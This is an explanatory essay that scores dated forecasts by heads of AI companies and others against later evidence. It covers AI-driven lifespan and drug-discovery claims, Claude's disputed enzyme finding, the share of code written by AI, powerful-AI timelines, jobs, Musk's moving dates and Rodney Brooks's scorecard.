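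Amodei bases his cancer forecast partly on the fall in cancer death rates, which has been about 2% a year. He concludes that we are on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. After 100 years at that pace, the death rate would be 13% of today's (0.98¹⁰⁰). He thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible, which would take 148 years at 2% a year. To achieve it in ten years, death rates would have to fall by 26% a year. A fall that steep would show clearly in national statistics almost at once, so this part of his forecast will be easy to check if people can agree on when the ten years began.

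That agreement may be hard to reach. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and wrote that on an aggressive timeline his whole list might come true 7 to 12 years after the essay, between late 2031 and late 2036. If powerful AI arrives later, those dates move back too, and a lack of medical progress before it arrives can't count against him.

### How a condition became a date

Amodei repeated the lifespan claim on 23 January 2025 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he reasoned that if AI can fit a century of biology into five to ten years, and if people would have needed a century to double the human lifespan, then "we may be able to get that in five to 10 years". The Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the article (2025) includes a further condition, "if we really get this AI stuff right".

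Other outlets dropped the qualifications. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* changed "may" to "will" in its headline, though the article did mention his remark that this was not an exact science. Medindia reported that lifespans could double by 2030, which requires taking the lower end of Amodei's range and counting from the day he spoke, as if powerful AI already existed.

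Windows Central wrote that AI would extend the human lifespan "by 150 years by 2037". Amodei had said that people might live *to* 150, whereas adding 150 years to today's life expectancy would give well over 200. The year 2037 is consistent with his condition, because it is ten years after 2027, the later of the two dates he gave in Davos for AI that outperforms people.

Anyone who grades the version in Medindia in 2030 will record a failed prediction that Amodei never made. He is partly to blame, since a five-to-ten-year range is easy to misread when its starting point is a separate forecast. His more recent statements are vaguer. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future on diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Nobody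 can grade that statement because it has no date or condition.

### Hassabis and the end of disease

Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he said on the American programme 60 Minutes that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, in CBS News's wording. ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* gives the timeframe as "the next decade or so", but it also reproduces his post of 22 April, which said only that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease". VentureBeat quotes a similar phrase from the programme, "one day maybe we can cure all disease".

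Within a few days, Hassabis made the prediction both with a rough date and without one. The dated version has lasted better. The page for an interview by Nickson, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), introduces Hassabis as believing that AI will help cure every disease "within a decade". Those are the host's words, and counting a decade from the interview, in mid-2026, moves the deadline from 2035 to 2036, though Hassabis himself hadn't changed it.

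The phrase "within reach" is about as hard to check as Brockman's "possible", even with a fixed deadline, because it could be true in 2035 without any fall in the number of hospital patients.

Hassabis also told 60 Minutes that it takes ten years and billions of dollars to design one drug, and that AI might reduce this "from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". The comparison is misleading because the whole process, including trials in people, takes roughly ten years, while the months or weeks could apply only to designing the molecule. In February 2026 he said that moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient", according to Fortune. A thousandth of ten years is less than four days, which is too short to run trials in people.

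### Where the years go

Work on a drug usually begins with a target, often a protein that helps cause the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes how the target behaves, then adjust it until the body absorbs it well and it does little harm. After testing it on animals, the developer asks a regulator for permission to test it on people.

| Step | Usual time | Share that move on | What mainly sets the time |
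|---|---|---|---|
| From target to a candidate molecule | 3 to 5 years | | Ideas, calculation and laboratory work |
| Safety tests in animals | Months or more | | How fast animals show harm |
| Phase 1: 20 to 100 people, for safety and dose | Several months | About 70% | Watching for side effects |
| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients, for first signs of benefit | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Recruiting and observing patients |
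| Phase 3: 300 to 3,000 patients, for proof of benefit | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Recruiting and observing patients |
| Review by a regulator | About a year | | Checking the evidence |

The time in the first row comes from the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. The figures for the three trial phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Multiplying the three shares gives a 6% to 7% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 passes all three phases. A 2021 study by the trade association BIO and two partners found a much higher pass rate in Phase 3, about 58%, but lower rates in the first two phases. Its overall rate was 7.9%, so both estimates imply that more than 90% of these drugs fail.

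The first row shows the clearest time saving so far. *TechBio 3.0* compares the usual three to five years with about 18 months for rentosertib, a lung drug from the company Insilico Medicine. The 18-month figure is the company's own, from its developers' paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, so another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution about it. Rentosertib is also a single successful project, which makes it a poor guide to the average.

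Isomorphic Labs claims an even larger gain for part of this step. Conventional screening tests collections of between 100,000 and a billion compounds, out of perhaps 10⁶⁰ that could in theory be drugs. According to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙* (2026), the company's president says its software searches that larger space in days instead of years. The company also says the software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how molecules fit into proteins. Nobody outside the company has replicated its benchmark results, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*.

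Even if these claims are all true, faster discovery alone can't produce Amodei's tenfold acceleration. If discovery takes five years, and trials and review take seven, a drug takes twelve years. Cutting discovery to one year makes it five times as fast but shortens the total by only a third, to eight years. Even if discovery took no time, trials and review would still take seven years, so the whole process would be at most 1.7 times as fast.

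Cheap discovery could also help by putting more candidates into trials at once. If each has a 6% chance of passing, ten candidates have a 46% chance of producing at least one drug. This assumes their chances are independent, but ten molecules aimed at the same wrong target would all fail.

AI could also choose better candidates. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1. If the true pass rate were the FDA's 70%, a result that good would occur only about 4% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, unless companies were choosier about what they tested. In Phase 2, only 4 of 10 had passed, which is no better than expected from older drugs. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe, while many drugs fail in Phase 2 because their target turns out not to matter much.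 On this small sample, AI was better at designing molecules than at finding what causes disease. Raising the Phase 1 pass rate to 88% without changing the later phases would increase a drug's overall chance of success only from about 6% to 8%.

### The drugs so far

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, AIAIAI.FYI reports. At least two candidates had failed, one in Phase 1 and one in an early Phase 2 trial. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. But Nimbus, which discovered it, used physics-based simulations as well as machine learning, and there is no agreed rule about how much AI must be involved for a drug to count as discovered by AI. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, enthusiasts and sceptics will probably disagree about whether it is the first AI drug.

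Rentosertib fits the label better, because Insilico used AI to both pick the target and design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK, which contributes to the scarring.

*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes an early Phase 2 trial in China in which researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and the rare side effects included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The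 Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 millilitres.

The result is promising, but the trial was very small. Each group had about 18 patients, so one patient who happened to gain half a litre would raise a group's average by 28 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years. The researchers called for larger and longer trials.

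Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a year-long comparison of the drug with a placebo in 320 patients. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will run at 47 Chinese centres and that its main measure is how fast breathing capacity declines. The company announced the first dose on 9 September 2026. Brockman's eighteen months run out in May 2028, so the last patient would have to start by about May 2027 to finish the year in time.

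The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 "under favorable conditions", according to Insilico Medicine (2026), which would mean 2029 or 2030. Insilico announced the candidate molecule in February 2021 after 18 months of discovery, so the drug would have taken ten or eleven years, about the average that Hassabis gave for drugs in general. Even in this best-known success of AI drug discovery, faster discovery has so far made little difference to when patients might get the drug.

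Isomorphic Labs has not reached that stage. In 2025 Hassabis said it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. On 20 January 2026 he changed this to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. The date moved back one year in about a year, a slippage of roughly 1, based on a single revision. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* repeated the new date in May 2026.

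On 17 November 2026 the company announced another $5 billion of investment. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said its laboratory and animal results were "setting the stage for clinical entry" but gave no date for a first trial. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) puts the total investment over three rounds at $7.7 billion. With six weeks left in the year, Hassabis could still meet his revised date. Even so, if the first trial begins at the start of 2027 and the remaining steps take seven years, Isomorphic's first drug would reach patients in early 2034, a little over a year before the end of the decade Hassabis gave for ending disease.

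### Who found the enzyme system?

Some claims about AI and medicine concern discoveries that come long before any drug. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Amodei told the Security Council the same day that the finding was preliminary but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism".

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to look for interesting new *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude, working as independent agents, spent 21 hours on the task. They collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to about 3,500, then to 20. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside an enzyme's gene, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases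 with tandem repeat arrays*.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had used Anthropic's models for three of those years and had shared key findings with the models. "It is essentially the same finding," he said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes.

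Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, which doesn't contradict Mestre, because he hadn't published. Scientists usually give formal credit to whoever publishes first, but dated files and drafts could show that his group knew of the system earlier. If they do, it would be fair to call ART "previously unpublished" but not "previously unknown".

It is harder to tell whether Claude found the system independently. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on his drafts. The company says it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. Mestre also points out that both groups analysed data from the same 2022 experiment. This may not mean much, because anyone studying ART would want a record of the RNA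 that the virus makes during an infection, and there may be few to choose from.

Yoon and colleagues' transcripts show the agent examining the DNA and identifying the repeats, and they also found signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude could detect the pattern in the data. It can't rule out that training on Mestre's drafts had made the model more likely to treat the pattern as important, because the same signals would presumably respond either way. Better tests would be to have an outside auditor search the training data for his text, and to repeat the agent's search with a model trained before he uploaded it.

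What ART does matters more for medicine, and nobody knows that yet. Anthropic's scientists put the repeated DNA into ordinary gut bacteria and confirmed that it produces small RNA molecules, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that the system can edit a gene. Even if it can, a treatment may be many years away, since CRISPR took eleven years to go from programmable tool to approved treatment.

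### The radiologists who kept their jobs

In a well-known 2016 forecast, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The five years ended in 2021, and the ten end in 2026.

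Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2025. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times that May that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, up 55% since Hinton's forecast. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places for new radiologists that year, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. If "completely obvious" means a probability of 95%, the five-year version of Hinton's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, where the worst possible score is 1.

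His claim about what AI could do was more accurate than his advice. In a Swedish trial that Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, radiologists who used AI found at least as many breast cancers as those who didn't, with 44% fewer scan readings. But people still made the decisions, and breast screening is an unusually repetitive part of the job. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out some procedures and explain results to other doctors.

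Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing. His advice to stop training radiologists depended on that timing. American doctors need about five years to specialise in radiology, so a hospital that took his advice in 2016 would have run out of newly trained radiologists in about 2021, when it still needed them.

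## What heads of AI companies predicted for 2025 and 2026

Several forecasts by the heads of AI companies had reached their deadlines by December 2026, and others will soon. Here are ten of them, along with who can measure each outcome.

| Forecast | Due | Who measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Companies for their own code, outsiders for public code | Missed |
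| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | The same | Undecidable as worded; missed without "may" |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Nobody in particular | Undecidable as worded; partly met without "may" |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | No agreed test | Missed |
| Musk, 2025: AI smarter than anyone at anything | End of 2026 | No agreed test | Open, very likely a miss |
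| Musk, 2015 to 2025: full self-driving in about a year | Yearly | Anyone with a Tesla | Missed repeatedly |
| Altman, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI can make "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Other scientists | Met, probably too cautious |
| Anthropic, 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Nobody named | Open |
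| Amodei, 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | 2030 | Government statisticians | Open |

Two of the verdicts have two versions. Someone who says that something "may" happen has claimed only that its probability is above zero, but audiences usually hear a forecast, so it seems fair to grade both the literal claim and the forecast.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In answer to a question about jobs on 10 March 2025, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in a year "we may be in a world" where AI wrote "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and check that it was secure.

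He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took it to mean "all the code produced", which is the natural reading. The six months ended on 10 September 2025, and the twelve months ended on 10 March 2026.

Since then, several groups have counted different kinds of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives Claude's share of the lines merged into the company's codebase, meaning those its engineers accepted for use. Before Anthropic published that figure, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* made an estimate from public statements and private conversations with employees. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites a count of production code, the code that runs in finished products.

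Other counts cover public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) counts commits, or saved sets of changes. Nesbitt's *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched the commits of 5,682 widely used open-source projects for four kinds of declared AI involvement. Amplifying (2026) looked for an AI agent's signature in a sample of 1,990 recent pull requests, which are proposals to change a project.

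| Code counted | AI's share | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged at Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 | Redwood Research |
| Merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| New code at Google | 75% | April 2026 | Google |
| Production code, 4.2 million developers | 26.9% | November 2025 to February 2026 | Lenz |
| Public commits, Claude Code only | 0.7% | Late September 2025 | Conffab |
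| Public commits, all AI coding tools | About 5% | March 2026 | Conffab |
| Commits to critical open-source projects | 0.48%, then 5.32% | August 2025, then July 2026 | Nesbitt |
| Public pull requests | 17.8% | December 2026 | Amplifying |

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was far too high if it covered all code. When The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast after six months, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

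The GitHub figures are minimums, because a programmer can use AI without leaving a trace. *Agentic Much?*, a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, estimates that 22% to 29% of them had adopted coding agents by February 2026, a much larger share than the commits alone suggest. But the twelve-month forecast would be right about public code only if AI had also written nearly all of the other 95% of commits without anyone declaring it.

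Redwood Research therefore used what it considered a charitable reading, that Amodei meant only Anthropic. The prediction was still wrong. In October 2025, AI was writing 90% of the code on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but closer to half across the company. Counting scripts that people run once and discard would have brought the company-wide share closer to 90%, but few people would consider those code a company has written.

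By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, cited in Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026). That was eighteen months after Amodei's forecast, three times as long as he had allowed.

Anthropic may have passed 90% a little earlier, because its figure for May is conservative. The lines it did not attribute to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 lines and other software generated 11, then people wrote only 9. Leaving out the automatically generated lines, Claude wrote 80 of the remaining 89, or about 90%.

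Whether the forecasts came true depends on whose code we count. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. For him, even the twelve-month forecast came true. For Anthropic as a whole, the 90% forecast came true about a year late. Google hadn't reached 90% by April 2026, and programmers in general were far below that.

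Amodei has judged his own forecast more generously. In October 2025 he said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then conceded that this was "not uniformly" so. In February 2026 he said that it "happened, at least at some places", according to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. If the forecast only had to come true at some places, it was far weaker than the one his audience heard.

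Outside graders have been harsher, but not uniformly. Taylor's yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, marks Amodei's forecast false "in the relevant sense" and rejects lines of code as a measure. Daring Fireball had saved the quotation for a year, expecting it to prove laughable, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" and had oversimplified.

A Redwood Research post also tried to quantify the error. It read "three to six months" as a median of four and a half months, with about a 65% chance of success within six. On that reading, Amodei's Brier score is 0.65², or 0.42, clearly worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving even odds. The post's author thought his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one *bit*. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving twice the probability to what actually happened, here 70% to a miss against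 Amodei's 35%. That is about as much evidence of skill as calling one coin toss correctly. The author's guess that Anthropic would need 9 to 15 months was much closer than Amodei's, and perhaps still slightly early.

### What the share of code measures

Patel objected that lines of code are a poor guide to progress. Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine, already write all the final lines of every program, and programmers still have jobs. Amodei agreed that his 90% had been "a very weak criterion" and set out a series of harder ones:

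1. AI writes 90% of the lines.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of today's tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

These are separate forecasts, and a company can be at the first stage while its staff work only moderately faster. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But in a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI had multiplied their output by about four. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

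METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to work out what the extra code implies. One model, which assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gave a multiplier between 2.33 and 2.66. METR says even this may be too high, because AI may write twice as many lines for the same function, much of the new code is for tools that nobody would have bothered to build before, and some researchers may be producing code for fun.

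Anthropic estimates that the overall speed-up in its research and development is "well short of" twofold. That can be true even if individual researchers work more than twice as fast, because their experiments still need computing time and someone has to read the results. Anthropic also reports that reviewing all the new code has become a bottleneck.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

In its most important forecast, Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". The definition, as Taylor quotes it, is close to the one in Amodei's 2024 essay. It requires Nobel-level ability in most disciplines and the ability to use every interface that a person doing digital work uses. If "early 2027" ends in March, the forecast has less than four months left.

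Amodei's personal dates are looser. In March 2025 he expected such systems in two, three or "maybe four" years (March 2027 to March 2029), with 70% to 80% confidence. In February 2026 his hunch was one to two years, "maybe more like one to three" (February 2027 to February 2029), which he called "more like a 50/50 thing". His window hardly moved in those eleven months.

A commenter on the essay *The case for AGI by 2030* found a less flattering pattern in earlier statements. Amodei had told Patel that something much like AGI was two to three years away, and twenty months later he was still predicting it in two to three years. His forecast had moved back by as much time as had passed, a slippage of 1. Both observations can be correct, because they cover different periods. But Amodei's personal range now extends two years beyond the date his company published, and Redwood Research worried in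 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if the prediction for the earlier date proved wrong.

The evidence in late 2026 is uneven. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof stands, it would meet almost anyone's standard for one discipline, but the definition requires meeting it in most disciplines. In June, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

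In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026). If they do slow down and powerful AI hasn't arrived by the spring of 2027, the original forecast should still count as a miss, because it made no exception for a slowdown. But Anthropic's defenders will be able to blame the slowdown, which would make the miss more forgivable.

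### Agents at work and jobs at risk

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents" enter the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of such tasks.

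The verdict in Newport's title is fair for tasks such as paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The forecast was more accurate for programming. Output per engineer at Anthropic began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. The forecast was only about the "first" agents and didn't specify how many companies had to change, so "partly met" seems about right.

Amodei made a much bolder forecast about jobs in 2025. He said that within five years AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20%, as Thubron recalls in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. The unemployment claim is easy to check, since 20% would be well above the American pandemic peak of about 15%. Checking the claim about entry-level jobs requires an agreed list of those jobs and a count of them in 2025, and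 Amodei supplied neither.

The evidence so far is mixed. Technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people in 2026 by the time Thubron wrote, against 124,000 in the whole of 2025. Companies reportedly linked many of these cuts to AI. But some were moving money from salaries to data centres, which is different from having AI do the work, and the totals don't separate junior staff from senior. In a survey of almost 1,000 executives, 99% expected AI to cause layoffs at their companies within two years, but this is another forecast, and even one layoff at a company would fulfil it.

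Altman, who had also warned about entry-level jobs, now thinks he was wrong about the short term. He told a conference in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". Thubron notes that Amodei has also begun to talk more about productivity.

Amodei had already explained in March 2025 why the job losses might come late. As long as AI can't do some small part of a job, the person who does that part becomes more productive. Eventually, he thought, "all those little islands will get picked off", and the person will no longer be needed. If he is right, employment could stay healthy for years before it falls. Healthy employment in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against his forecast, which is very hard to test before 2030.

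A forecast by Guive Assadi, also in Taylor's collection, can be tested more cleanly than Amodei's because it includes a probability as well as a threshold and a period. In 2025 Assadi gave a less than 30% chance that American unemployment would exceed 10% for any six months in the following five years.

### Elon Musk's moving dates

In April 2024 Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive "probably around the end of next year". Marcus quotes the forecast in *Review of past predictions*. Taylor rates it "mostly false" and notes that it is hard to evaluate, because AI systems are far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

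In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". His predicted date had moved one year later in nine to twenty months, depending on when in 2025 he spoke, so his slippage was between 0.6 and 1.3. The comparison is rough because this definition is stricter than his earlier one.

Musk's new deadline is 31 December 2026. His forecast will be wrong if the best people still beat AI at even one activity, and in late November Zvi Mowshowitz still called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. If "for sure" means 99%, Musk would get a Brier score of 0.98 for a wrong forecast, where 1 is the worst possible score.

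Musk also said in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars would arrive that year or the next, according to the same comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*. If the promised date was 2016 at the start and 2026 at the end, it slipped ten years in ten years, a slippage of 1. Tesla launched robotaxi services in Austin and San Francisco in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, but Musk had promised much more than that.

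A slippage of 1 can be reasonable when the predicted date is a median far in the future, but Musk kept saying *next year*. If he had meant only a 50% chance each time, the probability of ten misses in a row would be 1 in 1,024. The commenter gives no dated quotations, so the count is uncertain, but even six misses in a row would have a probability below 2%.

### OpenAI grades its own intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set two deadlines in October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) bases the claim on "our measurements" and defines an automated research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled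 researcher a few days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern,’ and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the grade. Much of the evidence concerns how heavily staff use the agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek points out that these figures show how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

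OpenAI's figures on success are more relevant. The company used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, counting only tasks with a clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

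The claim can still be true, since human interns need help too and the definition says "under human direction". But the published intervention rate covers tasks of four to eight hours, at most one working day, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days, for which OpenAI's summary gives no rate. The published rate also doesn't distinguish one correction in an afternoon, which is normal supervision, from ten, which would mean that the researcher was doing much of the work.

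OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an awkward number that nobody outside the company could have obtained. Still, outsiders can conclude only that OpenAI met its goal by its own measurements. In a better test, independent researchers would have chosen a set of tasks and a limit on interventions in October 2025, then run the tasks a year later. There is still time to do this for the automated researcher due in March 2028.

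### Salesmen with inside knowledge

Predicting fast progress helps people who run AI companies to raise money, recruit staff and win customers. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and OpenAI plans to follow, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Redwood Research thinks Amodei has an incentive to exaggerate the speed of progress and an incentive to claim that his forecasts came true. It was more troubled by the second.

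But they also see systems that outsiders haven't seen. When Amodei spoke in March 2025, Claude wrote only a small fraction of Anthropic's code. He got the date wrong, but he foresaw a rise that few outsiders would have expected, and Claude's share passed 80% in little more than a year.

Some of their behaviour is hard to explain as salesmanship. When OpenAI announced its intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and asked the industry to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Calling a product dangerous can make it sound powerful, but asking for mandatory safety rules is harder to explain as advertising because those rules could cost the company money.

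Amodei's spending is a better guide to his confidence than his interviews. He told Patel that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought computing power on the assumption that powerful AI would come in mid-2027 and the AI came a year later. He therefore buys less, which is sensible given that his date is a 50/50 hunch, but it means that even he doesn't rely on the date.

Heads of AI companies have clearly been too optimistic about dates, despite their inside knowledge. Amodei's 90% forecast, Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 and his forecasts for self-driving cars all expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scoreboard that uses AI models to check its verdicts, finds only one hit among five settled forecasts. But it deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and two of the five came from people who don't run AI companies,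 so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence about the average forecast by a chief executive.

OpenAI has also been too cautious at least once. In 2025 it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds, the significant ones came two years early. This forecast, like the one about the research intern, was about what AI would be able to do. The heads of these companies seem to be better at predicting that than at predicting how fast everyone else will use AI. Amodei's forecast about code was much closer to the truth inside Anthropic than outside it. Musk's forecast of superhuman AI is the exception, because it was about capability and still failed.

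The heads of AI companies may have believed their own predictions. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders had been among the first to believe that larger models would keep getting better. People who doubted this had less reason to start an AI company, so the heads of these companies were probably optimistic before they had anything to sell.

Discounting everything they say, or punishing them for being specific, would therefore be a mistake. Redwood Research worried that its criticism might discourage chief executives from giving dates and numbers, and said it would make a point of praising those who gave them. It also trusted Anthropic's precise written claims much more than Amodei's remarks in interviews. The prospectus is a good example, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic waited until AI was writing more than 90% of its code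 before including that figure, nearly a year after Amodei had called it "absolutely true" in conversation.

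## Sceptics' forecasts scored by the same standard

Heads of AI companies usually expect advances too early, but this doesn't show that sceptics are better forecasters, because few sceptics have published dates that anyone could check. Rodney Brooks is an exception. He began AI research as a graduate student in 1976, led a robotics group at MIT and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving and electric cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95.

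Brooks dates his predictions in three ways. "NET 2028" means something will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means it will happen by then, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, or not before 2050. As the dates pass, he marks each prediction accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. He never changes the original wording, so other people can mark the predictions too.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought them too pessimistic. People on Twitter called him a pessimist, for example, when he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

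He had also nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall back to $200. He wisely left this out because he knew nothing about pricing Bitcoin, so his scorecard omits a prediction that would have been badly wrong.

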